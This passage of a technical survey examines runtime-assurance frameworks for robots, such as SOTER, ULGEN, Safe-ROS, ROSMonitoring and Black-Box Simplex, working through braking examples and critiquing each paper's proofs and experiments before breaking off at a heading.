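Programmers can also base the choice of controller on output from Reelay, a monitoring tool for *metric temporal logic*, which expresses statements with time limits, such as "the robot has stayed within 40 centimetres of its path for the last five seconds". Reelay evaluates what has already happened, but a safety proof must cover what could happen before the next decision, so the programmer must choose limits strict enough for the safe controller to act in time.

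### ULGEN's rule on a short example

Every time a module runs, it follows the same procedure:

1. It looks up the current controller and how many times that controller has run since the last decision.
2. If it has not yet chosen a controller, or the count has reached the controller's decision frequency, it finds the region that contains the current state. It selects that region's controller and resets the count to zero.
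3. It runs the selected controller once and adds one to the count.

Suppose the delivery robot is again driving towards a wall, and can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared. Both controllers run every 0.025 seconds. The advanced controller has a decision frequency of 4 and the safe controller has one of 8, the values Yalcinkaya and colleagues use in their own illustration. The advanced controller's region contains the states from which the robot could still stop after 0.1 seconds of full throttle. By the earlier formula, these are the states with

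*d* ≥ *v*²/4 + 0.2*v* + 0.02.

If the advanced controller applies full throttle throughout, the module runs as follows:

| Time | Runs since last decision | Speed | Distance left | Edge of the advanced region | Controller that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | None yet | 3.00 m/s | 3.00 m | 2.87 m | Advanced |
| 0.025 s | 1 | 3.05 m/s | 2.92 m | 2.96 m | Advanced |
| 0.05 s | 2 | 3.10 m/s | 2.85 m | 3.04 m | Advanced |
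| 0.075 s | 3 | 3.15 m/s | 2.77 m | 3.13 m | Advanced |
| 0.1 s | 4 | 3.20 m/s | 2.69 m | 3.22 m | Safe |

The robot leaves the advanced controller's region after the first run, but that controller keeps control for three more runs. ULGEN permits this because the region only determines where the controller may *start*. At 0.1 seconds, the robot needs 2.56 metres to stop and has 2.69 metres available, so it is still in the operating region.

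The safe controller then brakes in blocks of eight runs. After seven blocks, the robot is 0.17 metres from the wall and moving at 0.4 metres per second. It is back in the advanced controller's region, so that controller takes over again.

With 0.1 seconds between decisions in both frameworks, SOTER's safe controller had to take over when the robot was 3.53 metres from the wall, while ULGEN can keep the advanced controller running until the robot is 2.87 metres away. A ULGEN module makes its decision and runs the chosen controller in one uninterrupted step. The safe controller therefore does not have to wait to be scheduled separately, and the module only needs to check one decision period ahead.

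### ULGEN's conditions and theorems

A ULGEN module is well-formed if it satisfies three conditions, P1 to P3, which differ from SOTER's conditions with similar names. In the table, φ(*c*) is the region of controller *c*, Δ(*c*) is its decision frequency and Φ is the operating region. *U* contains the regions of all the advanced controllers. ReachSet(*S*, *c*, *n*) contains the states that follow each of the first *n* runs of *c*, starting anywhere in *S*. A star stands for any controller or any number of runs.

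| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | For every safe controller *c*: ReachSet(φ(*c*) ∪ *U*, *c*, ∗) ⊆ Φ | A safe controller keeps the system in the operating region from its own region or any advanced controller's region |
| P2 | If an advanced region is reachable, some finite sequence of safe controllers leads to one | Where recovery is possible, the safe controllers eventually achieve it |
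| P3 | For every advanced controller *c*: ReachSet(φ(*c*), ∗, Δ(*c*)) ⊆ Φ | No controller can take the system from *c*'s region out of the operating region before the next decision |

By Theorem 1, a well-formed module that starts in its operating region never leaves it. At each decision, the state lies in exactly one controller's region. If that controller is a safe one, P1 guarantees that the system stays in Φ. If it is an advanced one, P3 guarantees this until the next decision. The state is then in some controller's region again, so the argument repeats. As in SOTER, the safety proof does not need the recovery condition.

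Theorem 2 extends the result to a state machine that changes modules, as the plan executor does when the battery runs low. Two modules in the machine may share variables only if they have the same operating region. Otherwise one module could move the system to a state that is unsafe for the other. Code outside the modules must not change their variables.

The printed definition makes the machine's operating region the *union* of its modules' regions, which, taken literally, would count a machine as safe when only one of its modules is safe. The proof works if every module starts in its own region, which is presumably what Yalcinkaya and colleagues intended.

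Theorem 3 guarantees that every machine in a program stays in its operating region if all the machines are well-formed and no two share a variable.

The compiler enforces a few of the rules, such as the rule that no two states share a module, but it does not check P1, P2 or P3. ULGEN also does not yet support the systematic testing that P and SOTER offer, because Yalcinkaya and colleagues left testing programs with real-time behaviour to future work.

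### Where the model and the robot differ

ULGEN models a controller as a function that takes the values of the module's variables and returns new values. A real controller returns a motor command, and the robot's new position also depends on its speed, the floor and the wind. To apply the theorems to a robot, engineers have to include its physical response in the function.

This matters most for P3, which allows any controller, written as a star, in place of the advanced one. As in SOTER, engineers have to limit the star to what the motors and the robot's body can do, because an unrestricted function could move the robot through a wall in a single run.

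A function also returns only one result for each input, but a robot can end up in different places depending on the wind or the grip of its wheels. P1 must hold for all of those places, so engineers would have to replace the single result with a set of results. They would also have to check the motion between runs, because ReachSet contains only the states at the end of each run. At 3 metres per second, a robot covers about 5 centimetres in 16 milliseconds.

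#### Controllers that do not finish

Because ULGEN's step runs uninterrupted, its decision module cannot make its next decision until the current controller returns, whereas SOTER's is a separate node that can run while the advanced controller is still computing. If ULGEN's advanced controller is a neural network or an outside planner that gets stuck in a loop, the safe controller never takes over.

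The theorems exclude this case because they assume that every run produces a result. Yalcinkaya and colleagues don't describe a time limit that would enforce this assumption. A programmer could run the slow computation in a separate process and have the module read only the latest result, much as Nesti and colleagues did with their neural network.

#### Machines that move the same robot

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on the fact that machines that share no variables cannot change one another's safety conditions, so each runs as if it were alone. This holds for variables in a computer's memory, but machines on the same robot also share a body and a battery, through which one machine could affect another's safety.

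In the patrol robot, the plan executor drives the wheels and a battery observer tracks the charge. The program violates the condition of Theorem 3 if both use the same variable for the charge, but formally satisfies it if each keeps its own copy. Even with separate copies, every movement of the wheels lowers the next charge reading by an amount that the battery observer's controllers do not determine. The observer's operating region could therefore be safe when the observer runs alone but unsafe when the robot drives.

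As with SOTER's battery module, the programmer needs a contract between the battery observer and the plan executor, and has to prove the observer's P1 and P3 for the most energy-intensive driving that the plan executor permits. ULGEN can send the plan executor a message to save energy, but its module declarations do not record or check a limit on energy use.

### ULGEN's experiments

Yalcinkaya and colleagues tested ULGEN in five case studies, three of them simulated and two on a Kobuki, a small wheeled robot base:

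| Case study | Test | Result with ULGEN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated braking | 100 runs each with one and two processing threads | Stopped in time in every run | SOTER stopped in time with one thread but failed in 82% of runs with two |
| Simulated patrol | 100 runs, over 5 hours in total | The battery never ran out | Safe controllers alone generally kept more charge |
| Simulated patrol among obstacles and four other robots | 50 runs, over 7 hours in total | The battery never ran out, and the robot avoided forbidden areas | Safe controllers alone generally kept more charge |
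| Kobuki patrol | Three laps | Stayed within 40 cm of the path | The advanced controller alone strayed further |
| Kobuki exploration | Two laps with an unknown obstacle | Kept within the 30 cm limit | The advanced controller alone strayed, then hit the obstacle on the second lap |

#### The comparison with SOTER

In the braking test, the advanced controller drove a robot forward and the safe controller had to stop it at a set position. The ULGEN program was 50 lines long and the SOTER program was 100. Yalcinkaya and colleagues attribute SOTER's failures to the order in which its nodes ran. They write that the theory predicted such failures, because SOTER does not fix the order of nodes due at the same time.

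This explanation is incomplete. SOTER's rule checks two periods ahead so that the module stays safe whatever order its nodes run in, provided that every node runs on time. The failures therefore point to late nodes, a switching test with too little margin, or both. Yalcinkaya and colleagues do not report the margin. They also describe SOTER's timing as relying on *busy waits*, loops that occupy the processor until the right moment, whereas Desai and colleagues had used operating-system timers. Busy waits can delay other nodes.

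The 82% failure rate is good evidence that this SOTER program was unsafe with two threads. It does not measure how often a well-formed SOTER module would fail on a computer that runs its nodes on time. ULGEN had no failures in 100 runs, but a true failure rate of up to about 3% remains plausible.

ULGEN removes the ordering problem within a module, but the module can still run late. It uses ordinary operating-system timers, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues consider unreliable for systems with hard deadlines. A late timer delays the decision and the safe controller together, so the kind of delay that crashed SOTER's drone could also crash a robot running ULGEN.

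#### The patrol simulations

For both simulated patrols, Yalcinkaya and colleagues deliberately used a poor advanced controller that ignored its input, turning left with a probability of 20% and otherwise moving forward. They used VerifAI, a tool that searches for conditions under which a system fails, to vary the starting positions of the robot and the charger. In the more complex patrol, VerifAI also varied the positions of the obstacles and the other robots.

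The robot never ran out of charge, even though its random movements wasted energy on the way to the charger. The plan executor's advanced controller used up charge that the battery observer had to protect, which is a physical link that Theorem 3 leaves out. Starting the return at 20% charge in the simpler patrol and 40% in the larger one left enough reserve in these runs. The search varied the layout but did not look for the most wasteful sequence of commands, so the runs do not establish a worst case.

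The plan executor in the larger patrol had two safe controllers, one for following the path and one for avoiding collisions. Their share of the work differed little between its two states:

| Patrol and state | Advanced controller | Path-following safe controller | Collision-avoidance safe controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler patrol, normal | 46% | 54% | None |
| Simpler patrol, low battery | 16% | 84% | None |
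| Larger patrol, normal | 45% | 47% | 8% |
| Larger patrol, low battery | 42% | 47% | 11% |

Yalcinkaya and colleagues conclude that ULGEN maximises the use of advanced controllers. The percentages show that ULGEN used them often, but not that using them more often would have been unsafe.

The larger patrol had eight requirements, including collision avoidance. VerifAI searched only for battery failures and entries into forbidden areas, and the reported safety results cover only those two. The 50 runs therefore show that ULGEN can combine several controllers, but they provide no collision rate.

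#### The Kobuki robot

The Kobuki tests are stronger evidence in one respect, because they used real wheels and sensors. The program ran on a Raspberry Pi 3. On the patrol, ULGEN's mission time was between the fast and safe controllers' times, and only the fast controller broke the 40-centimetre limit.

In the exploration test, ULGEN used only safe controllers on the first lap while the robot looked for obstacles, so it gained no speed. On the second lap, it could use the advanced controller in areas it had found to be safe. The rules allowed the robot to leave its path while steering round an obstacle it had bumped into, so the test did not require it to avoid all contact.

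These are short missions of two or three laps on a slow robot. They show that the software works on a small computer, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

#### What empirical tuning does to the guarantee

Yalcinkaya and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the gradual tuning described earlier, starting from a decision frequency of one. Their paper does not cover methods for calculating settings that satisfy P3. They tuned the decision frequencies on the Kobuki for performance.

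The wall example shows how this can break the guarantee. Suppose a controller runs every 16 milliseconds and the module decides after every 10 runs. At 3 metres per second, the advanced region must begin at least 3.26 metres from the wall. If the programmer changes the module to decide after every 50 runs, that distance grows to 8.33 metres. A robot whose advanced controller rarely accelerates towards a wall might pass many tests with the old region and the new interval, even though P3 no longer holds.

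Theorem 1 does not apply to the final settings until someone proves P3 for them, and until then the tests are the only evidence of safety. Yalcinkaya and colleagues do not prove P3 for their case studies.

### Adding safety monitors to ROS

Other frameworks leave existing robot programs in place and intercept the messages between them. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) traces this approach to ROSRV, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2014. ROSRV uses automatically generated monitors to check ROS commands and messages against formal rules. The later ROSMonitoring framework moved the rule-checking into a separate program, called an *oracle*, so engineers can change the rule language without changing the code that intercepts messages.

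#### Safe-ROS

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) designed *Safe-ROS*, an architecture for robots that inspect nuclear sites. They used a Scout Mini, the same model of rover that Nesti and colleagues used. Standard ROS navigation software drove the rover between inspection points, and a separate safety function could stop it. They implemented one requirement from an earlier hazard analysis: the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

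The safety function is a single-rule program written in Gwendolen, a language for software agents that act on explicit beliefs. If the shortest lidar reading falls below 5 centimetres, the agent gains the belief "too close", sends a stop signal and records the belief "stopped". A small Python program between the navigation software and the motors normally forwards each speed command. When it receives the stop signal, it sends a speed of zero instead.

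Benjumea and colleagues verified two parts of this design:

- A model checker established that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.
- Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, established that a model of the Python program sends zero speed after a stop request and otherwise forwards commands unchanged.

These proofs cover the logic of the intervention, but not the physical requirement. The model checker cannot express the deadline implied by "immediately", so Benjumea and colleagues replaced the word with "eventually". The agent also does not measure its speed before recording that it has stopped.

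According to the braking formula, a robot with the delivery robot's brakes can stop within 5 centimetres only from a speed of up to about 0.45 metres per second, even if it reacts instantly. The printed code also compares the raw lidar reading with 5 centimetres. The lidar measures distance from itself, so unless it sits at the edge of the robot, the robot's body could touch an obstacle before the reading falls that low.

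The proof also does not establish that the robot resumes normal driving as described. Benjumea and colleagues write that the Python program resumes forwarding commands when stop signals end. In their Dafny model, however, the program leaves the stopped state only when it receives an explicit message to do so, and the printed agent code sends only stop messages.

They tested the system in a simulated nuclear store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. They report that the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but not how many trials they ran. In the simulation, the safety function intervened so often that they had to adjust the navigation software.

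Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping may leave a robot in a dangerous place. They ran both sides on the same computer with the same lidar, although they intend a final system to use separate hardware and sensors. The prototype shows how to trace one requirement from a hazard analysis to verified code, but the timing, sensing and braking still need separate evidence.

#### ROSMonitoring for long-running actions

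Monitors that intercept single messages have difficulty with an *action*, the ROS 2 mechanism for a long task such as driving to a room. A program sends a goal, a server accepts or rejects it, and progress reports follow until the task ends. ROS 2 splits this exchange across five channels. If a monitor blocks a progress report, the robot keeps driving, because the server is still carrying out the goal.

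Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended ROSMonitoring to track each goal by its identifier across all five channels. Their monitor can reject a goal before it reaches the server or send the server a request to cancel one it has already accepted. It also sends a valid reply to the program that sent the goal, so that the program does not wait forever.

They tested it on a simulated wheeled robot with an arm and a gripper. One software package handled driving and another handled the arm, and neither had full information about what the other was doing. The monitor enforced three rules:

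- Driving may start only when the arm is in one of two compact positions.
- The arm may not start a new movement during driving.
- The gripper may not start to open during driving.

In one scenario, a program tried to unfold the arm while the robot was driving. In another, a program tried to open the gripper while the robot was carrying a box. Without the monitor, the arm moved and the box fell. With it, both attempts failed and the robot kept driving.

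The three rules still allow the arm to move while the robot is driving. Suppose the arm receives a valid request to unfold just before a driving request arrives. The arm is still in its compact position, so the monitor allows the robot to drive, and the arm unfolds as it drives. To prevent this, the first rule would also have to require that no arm movement is in progress. Action monitoring makes such a rule possible, but the engineer has to think of including it.

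The monitor also adds delay, because it waits for the oracle's answer to each message. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured this delay using very short computing tasks and an oracle that approved everything. The median run took 6.5 times as long with monitoring. In the largest test, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The median delay per goal rose from about 5 milliseconds for the shortest results to 17 milliseconds for the longest.

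A delay of this size matters little when a robot starts a one-minute drive, but it could matter for frequent commands. The test ran only one goal at a time, and simultaneous goals could delay one another further because all of a monitor's channels share one connection to the oracle.

ROSMonitoring has no safe controller responsible for bringing the robot to safety. Rejecting a new arm movement is enough if the arm can safely stay where it is. Cancelling a drive while the robot is on a railway crossing may not be enough, in which case the engineer would need a separate recovery action.

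### Available code and comparison

The code for SOTER on ROS and ULGEN is public, but it is unclear whether anyone still maintains it. In February 2026, Shivakumar and colleagues' repository for SOTER on ROS had 25 commits from two contributors and no packaged release. Its instructions use catkin, the build system of the original ROS, and do not specify a version of P. Yalcinkaya and colleagues released ULGEN's toolkit with their paper. A team that adopts either framework will probably have to update and maintain the code itself.

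| Framework | What the programmer writes | What the proof covers | Main evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTER | Modules with two controllers and two switching tests | Safety of each well-formed module, and of modules combined under strict independence | 104 simulated hours with 34 crashes |
| SOTER on ROS | P state machines, C++ controllers and a decision module | SOTER's theorem does not cover the waypoint test | Simulated drone and delivery robots, without failure counts |
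| ULGEN | Modules with several controllers, regions and decision frequencies | Safety of well-formed modules, and of machines that share no variables | 250 simulated runs without a reported safety failure (excluding the single-thread braking runs), and two short studies on a real robot |
| Safe-ROS | A safety rule and a program that can override speed commands | The logic of one stop rule, without its timing or braking | Simulation and laboratory tests, without trial counts |
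| ROSMonitoring for actions | Rules about goals and their progress | No general proof of robot safety | Two simulated scenarios and a large test of delay |

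## Where do the safe controller and the switching rule come from?

SOTER's theorem assumes the programmer already has a safe controller that works from every safe state, and a test for when the advanced controller could leave those states. For a robot that drives straight at a wall, both follow from the braking formula. A drone moves in three dimensions, so Desai and colleagues needed specialised software to obtain them. Later designs reduce the work of obtaining the controller and test, spread it over the robot's working life, or do it while the robot runs.

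### The calculations behind SOTER's drone

Desai and colleagues built the drone's safe controller with a method called FaSTrack. FaSTrack plans with a simple model, such as a point that moves at a steady speed and can turn on the spot. A tracking controller then makes the real drone, which has inertia, follow that point. Before the flight, software solves a game in which the point and the wind act to widen the gap between the point and the drone, while the tracking controller acts to narrow it. The solution gives the best command for every relative position and speed, and the largest gap that can open. If that gap is 0.3 metres, a planner that keeps the point more than 0.3 metres from every obstacle also keeps the drone clear of them.

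They calculated the switching boundary with a *level-set method*. This method gives every state *s* a score ℓ(*s*), which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. It then works backwards in small time steps d*t*. *V*(*s*, *t*) is the lowest score that the worst possible commands could produce within time *t*, starting from *s*:

*V*(*s*, *t* + d*t*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), min over *u* of *V*(*s*ᵤ, *t*) }.

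Here *s*ᵤ is the state that command *u* leads to after d*t*, and *V*(*s*, 0) = ℓ(*s*). Once the calculation reaches *t* = 2Δ, it has found the switching boundary. The safe controller must take over wherever *V* is negative. For the delivery robot, the score ℓ = *d* − *v*²/4 gives

*V*(*s*, 2Δ) = *d* − *v*²/4 − 4*v*Δ − 8Δ²,

which is zero at exactly the switching distance derived earlier.

Most robots have no such formula, so the computer stores *V* as a table of values at the points of a grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the table grows a hundredfold with every variable:

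| State variables | Example | Table entries | Memory at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance and speed | 10⁴ | 40 kilobytes |
| 4 | Position and velocity on a floor | 10⁸ | 400 megabytes |
| 6 | Position and velocity in the air | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 12 | The same, with tilt and rotation | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

Engineers can sometimes split the problem into smaller ones. For example, treating a drone's motion along each axis separately, with four variables per axis, replaces one table of 10²⁴ entries with three of 10⁸. The result is then only as accurate as the assumption that the axes do not affect one another.

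### Checking a backup plan while the robot runs

A robot is only ever in one state at a time, so a table covering every state contains a great deal that the robot will never use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid the table by checking a single backup plan at every step. Nobody has to verify the backup controller in advance, and it may even be wrong. Each step works as follows:

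1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller proposes a plan, which is a list of commands that begins with the one from the advanced controller.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the robot would stay safe throughout, and would remain safe forever if it kept repeating the last command, the module stores this plan in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old plan.
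4. The robot carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command unless it is the last one left.

Suppose the delivery robot is again 3 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, with steps of 0.1 seconds. The neural network outputs a full-throttle command, and the backup controller completes the plan by adding braking until the robot stops. After the full-throttle step, the robot would be 2.69 metres from the wall and need 2.56 metres to stop, so the module accepts the plan. At the next step, the network outputs full throttle again. This time the robot would end up 2.36 metres from the wall and need 2.89 metres to stop, so the module rejects the new plan. The robot carries out the braking from the first plan and stops 0.13 metres from the wall.

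With the same period, SOTER's safe controller would have taken control 3.53 metres from the wall. Black-Box Simplex can switch later because it checks only the command the network has chosen.

The safety theorem holds because the robot starts with a safe plan, the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan, and carrying out one command of a safe plan leaves a safe plan. A second theorem states that the advanced controller keeps control throughout, a property called *transparency*, if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. A worse backup controller leaves the robot just as safe but causes more interruptions of the advanced controller.

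If the check overruns its time limit, the decision module abandons it and follows the stored plan, so a slow calculation does not break the guarantee either. The module still has to send each command on time.

The hard part is now step 3, where the module must check whether a plan is safe forever. A car can pull over and stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its plan might end in a circle that no other aircraft crosses. The simulation also has to match the real machine. If the wind or the sensors add uncertainty, the module must calculate a reachable set for the plan instead of a single path.

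#### Robots crossing a circle

Mehmood and colleagues first simulated robots that start evenly spaced around a circle and swap sides. Both controllers solve an optimisation problem at each step but may not find the best answer. Mehmood and colleagues reduced the number of iterations to provoke mistakes. With seven robots, the backup controller produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The decision module rejected it and used the previous plan to bring the robots to safety. With 12 robots, the module rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots still reached their targets. They stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7.

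However, this experiment's test for permanent safety could accept unsafe plans. A plan passes if the robots keep their distance until it ends and the straight lines along which they then travel do not cross. Two robots on parallel lines 1 unit apart would pass, yet a fast one could later overtake a slow one at a distance of 1 unit, which counts as a collision. The backup controller sends the robots outwards from the centre, so their paths normally spread apart and this flaw may never have mattered. Still, the test does not guarantee that the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans, as the safety theorem requires.

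Accounting for uncertainty added little computing time. A laptop calculated the plan's reachable set in about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with 28 state variables in total. These robots have linear dynamics, which makes the calculation unusually easy. The stored plan also can't be adjusted to correct errors as they arise, so an uncertain speed makes the reachable set wider with every step.

#### Fifteen fighter aircraft

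The other experiment used a detailed model of the F-16 with 16 state variables per aircraft. The advanced controller flew each aircraft straight across a circle, so that they would all meet in the middle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks trained to imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original lookup table took up hundreds of gigabytes. The networks were designed only to choose how one aircraft should turn to avoid one other. For larger groups, Mehmood and colleagues used the networks' output for the nearest aircraft.

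| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed. A table over all 240 state variables would have been impossible to compute.

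The decision module chose a plan every two seconds of simulated time, but the results do not show that it could do this fast enough in real flight. The laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could check only about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second interval, but a plan has to include the avoiding turns plus several seconds in which all the aircraft move apart. Parallel processors might make the simulation fast enough. The design assumes that one computer commands every aircraft, and the simulation contained no wind.

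### Replacing the table with a formula

A *barrier certificate* is a function *h* of the state that is negative in every unsafe state. Once *h* is zero or more, the safe controller keeps it from falling below zero. For the delivery robot, *h* = *d* − *v*²/4 is a barrier certificate because its value stays constant under full braking.

In their review of switching rules, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a barrier-based form of Simplex. The decision module predicts *h* one control period ahead with a Taylor expansion, which uses the present value, the present rate of change and a limit on the error. At full throttle, the delivery robot's *h* falls at a rate of 2*v*, and the error over a time *t* is at most 2*t*². The advanced controller may therefore continue for another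 period *t* if

*h* − 2*vt* − 2*t*² ≥ 0.

With *t* = 0.1 seconds and a speed of 3 metres per second, this requires 2.87 metres, which matches the earlier result for a look-ahead of one period.

The check takes a few arithmetic operations, however many state variables the robot has. Finding *h* is harder, and Jäger and colleagues call it an open problem for robots with nonlinear motion and limited motors. The decision module also switches too early if *h* fits the robot's true limits badly or if the error limit has to hold over a wide range of states.

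#### Safety filters

The same function can drive a safety filter. At each step, the filter chooses the command *u* that

minimises ‖*u* − *u*_AC‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where *u*_AC is the advanced controller's command, *u* must lie within the motors' limits, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The constraint lets *h* fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

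For the delivery robot, the constraint limits the acceleration to at most 2(α*h*/*v* − 1). With α = 5 per second, a speed of 3 metres per second and a network that demands full throttle, the filter gives these commands:

| Distance from the wall | *h* | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3.45 m | 1.20 | 2.0 m/s² (unchanged) |
| 3.00 m | 0.75 | 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.55 m | 0.30 | −1.0 m/s² |
| 2.25 m | 0 | −2.0 m/s² (full braking) |

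The filter changes the command gradually, although the formula assumes continuous adjustment, and a filter that runs at intervals needs an extra margin.

When the command affects the motion linearly, as it does here, a computer can solve the problem quickly and reliably. For other robots, solving it can take unpredictably long. Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints, for example when one obstacle requires braking and another requires accelerating. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a filter then loses its guarantee, whereas Black-Box Simplex still has a stored plan. Jäger and colleagues note that small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors.

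Another option is *blending*, which mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the safe one more weight as danger approaches. The commands change smoothly, but the mixture can be worse than either controller alone. If one controller steers left around a post and the other right, their average drives the robot straight into it.

### Extending the proven region during operation

Software that calculates reachable sets usually encloses the true set in simple shapes such as boxes, and each step of the calculation adds some unreachable states to the boxes. The software may therefore fail to prove that a state is safe even though the safe controller could handle it. The robot then switches to the safe controller more often than it needs to.

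In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) start with a small proven region and enlarge it where the robot turns out to need more room. Before the robot starts, their software calculates which states the safe controller can reach from a set of starting states. It continues until it finds a *fixpoint*, where every later state already belongs to the calculated set, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

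When the advanced controller is about to leave the proven region, the safe controller takes over. The software then examines the states that the rejected command would have led to:

- If it can prove that the safe controller would have coped with them, it adds them to the region, along with every state that the safe controller would have passed through. The next time the advanced controller issues such a command, the decision module allows it.
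- If it can't, it looks for a *patch*, a short list of commands that leads from those states back into the proven region. A successful patch becomes part of the safe controller.

The safe controller already controls the robot during this analysis, so a slow proof reduces performance but not safety. Black-Box Simplex repeats its check at every step, even on a route the robot has driven before. The adaptive design stores its results, so it needs fewer new proofs as long as the advanced controller behaves as it has before.

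Maderbacher and colleagues also handle requirements with deadlines. Their method covers three kinds of statement, written in *signal temporal logic*:

| Statement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G(φ) | φ is always true | The robot never touches a wall |
| F[0,*t*](φ) | φ becomes true within time *t* | The robot reaches the loading bay within five minutes |
| G(ψ → F[0,*t*](φ)) | Whenever ψ is true, φ becomes true within *t* | Whenever the battery is low, the robot reaches a charger within ten minutes |

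The software turns each statement into a small monitor with a timer and adds it to the robot's model. A missed deadline then becomes another unsafe state, so the ordinary reachability calculation can rule it out. Each timer adds a variable to the model. Maderbacher and colleagues believe that no earlier Simplex design enforced more than "always safe" properties, although Phan and colleagues had outlined a proof that their rover meets a mission deadline.

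The method requires a model in which the rates of change depend linearly on the state, apart from sudden jumps between modes. Engineers have to approximate a steered vehicle's motion to fit this form, because the vehicle's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading. Maderbacher and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car on a race track.

### Choosing among several safe controllers

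A single safe controller has to suit every situation, which limits the states from which it can recover. Jäger and colleagues instead use several for a robot that drives along a pavement and must stay within 1 metre of its path. They describe the robot's error with two numbers, the sideways distance from the path and the difference in heading.

Part of the calculation is done at design time and the rest during operation. At design time, software divides the possible errors into small cells and the possible curvatures of the path into narrow ranges. For each range, it proves which cells a controller can bring the robot back from without crossing the 1-metre limit. During operation, the robot checks the curvature of the path ahead and keeps only the cells that are safe for every curvature it may meet while recovering, so it does not have to allow for sharp bends when the path ahead is gentle.

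The decision module predicts where the advanced controller's command will take the robot. It allows the command if at least one safe controller could recover from there. During a recovery, it can switch to a faster safe controller once the robot's error is small enough. The advanced controller resumes when the robot enters a small region around the path where the safe controller is provably stable.

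The proofs for a single controller took about 100 minutes on a laptop, even with only two error variables and one curvature. Jäger and colleagues tried 24 settings of a standard path-following controller and kept two, designed for 1 and 1.5 metres per second. In operation, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

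#### Results in simulation and on a real robot

In the first simulations, the robot moved exactly as the proofs assumed. Jäger and colleagues reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per design, and the robot always stayed within 1 metre of the path. With both safe controllers available, the advanced controller could drift 0.44 metres on average before a safe controller took over. With only one available, the average was 0.41 or 0.39 metres, depending on which one it was.

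On the real robot, a look-ahead of one control period failed badly, and the robot strayed up to 11.4 metres from its path. The model had left out wheel slip, slow motors and limits on acceleration. Jäger and colleagues then tried longer look-aheads on circular paths of three sizes. Each cell below gives the number of times the robot broke the 1-metre limit, followed by the number of takeovers:

| Look-ahead | Slower controller | Faster controller | Both |
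|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 10 / 16 | 9 / 20 | 8 / 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 / 24 | 14 / 18 | 9 / 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 / 41 | 0 / 45 | 3 / 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 / 25 | 0 / 21 | 0 / 24 |

The controllers were unsafe together at half a second, although each was safe alone. The failures happened when the decision module switched to the faster controller during a recovery. This switching was meant to improve the design, but it also used up the design's margin.

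The robot then followed an urban track, controlled by a neural network trained on human driving. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the safe controllers took over about once in each of three runs, apart from some activations at the start and end of the track that Jäger and colleagues exclude. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. Jäger and colleagues write that the framework guarantees physical safety, but the proof covers only the simplified model. They chose the longer look-ahead by experiment, as ULGEN's developers did with their decision frequencies, so the evidence for the real robot comes from the tests.

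### Can a switching rule be both safe and efficient?

Many designs let the untrusted controller continue as long as its predicted behaviour stays out of the unsafe set. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail, using an example with a starting state, a middle state and an unsafe state. In the starting state, the safe controller keeps the system there, while the untrusted controller moves it to the middle state. From there, both controllers lead to the unsafe state.

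A rule that checks only one step ahead lets the untrusted controller enter the middle state, because that state is not itself unsafe. After that, nothing can prevent the failure. A longer look-ahead doesn't solve the problem in general, because the path to the failure may be longer too. Any fixed look-ahead repeats the earlier mistake of treating "not touching the wall" as the safe set.

SOTER's condition P2a rules this out by requiring the safe set to be a *recoverable set*, one that the system never leaves under the safe controller. However, Miller and colleagues change one detail of their example to show that switching at the edge of such a set can be too cautious. In the changed example, the untrusted controller leads from the middle state back to the starting state, while the safe controller still leads to the unsafe one. The recoverable set contains only the starting state, so the untrusted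 controller never runs under this rule, even though running it all the time would be safe.

For example, if a drone's safe controller can't recover inside a narrow gap, recoverable-set switching keeps the drone out, even if its untrusted learned controller gets through every time. Letting the drone in would mean relying on the learned controller, with no backup if it fails halfway. The caution is unnecessary only if engineers know how the learned controller behaves in the gap.

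#### Learning when to switch

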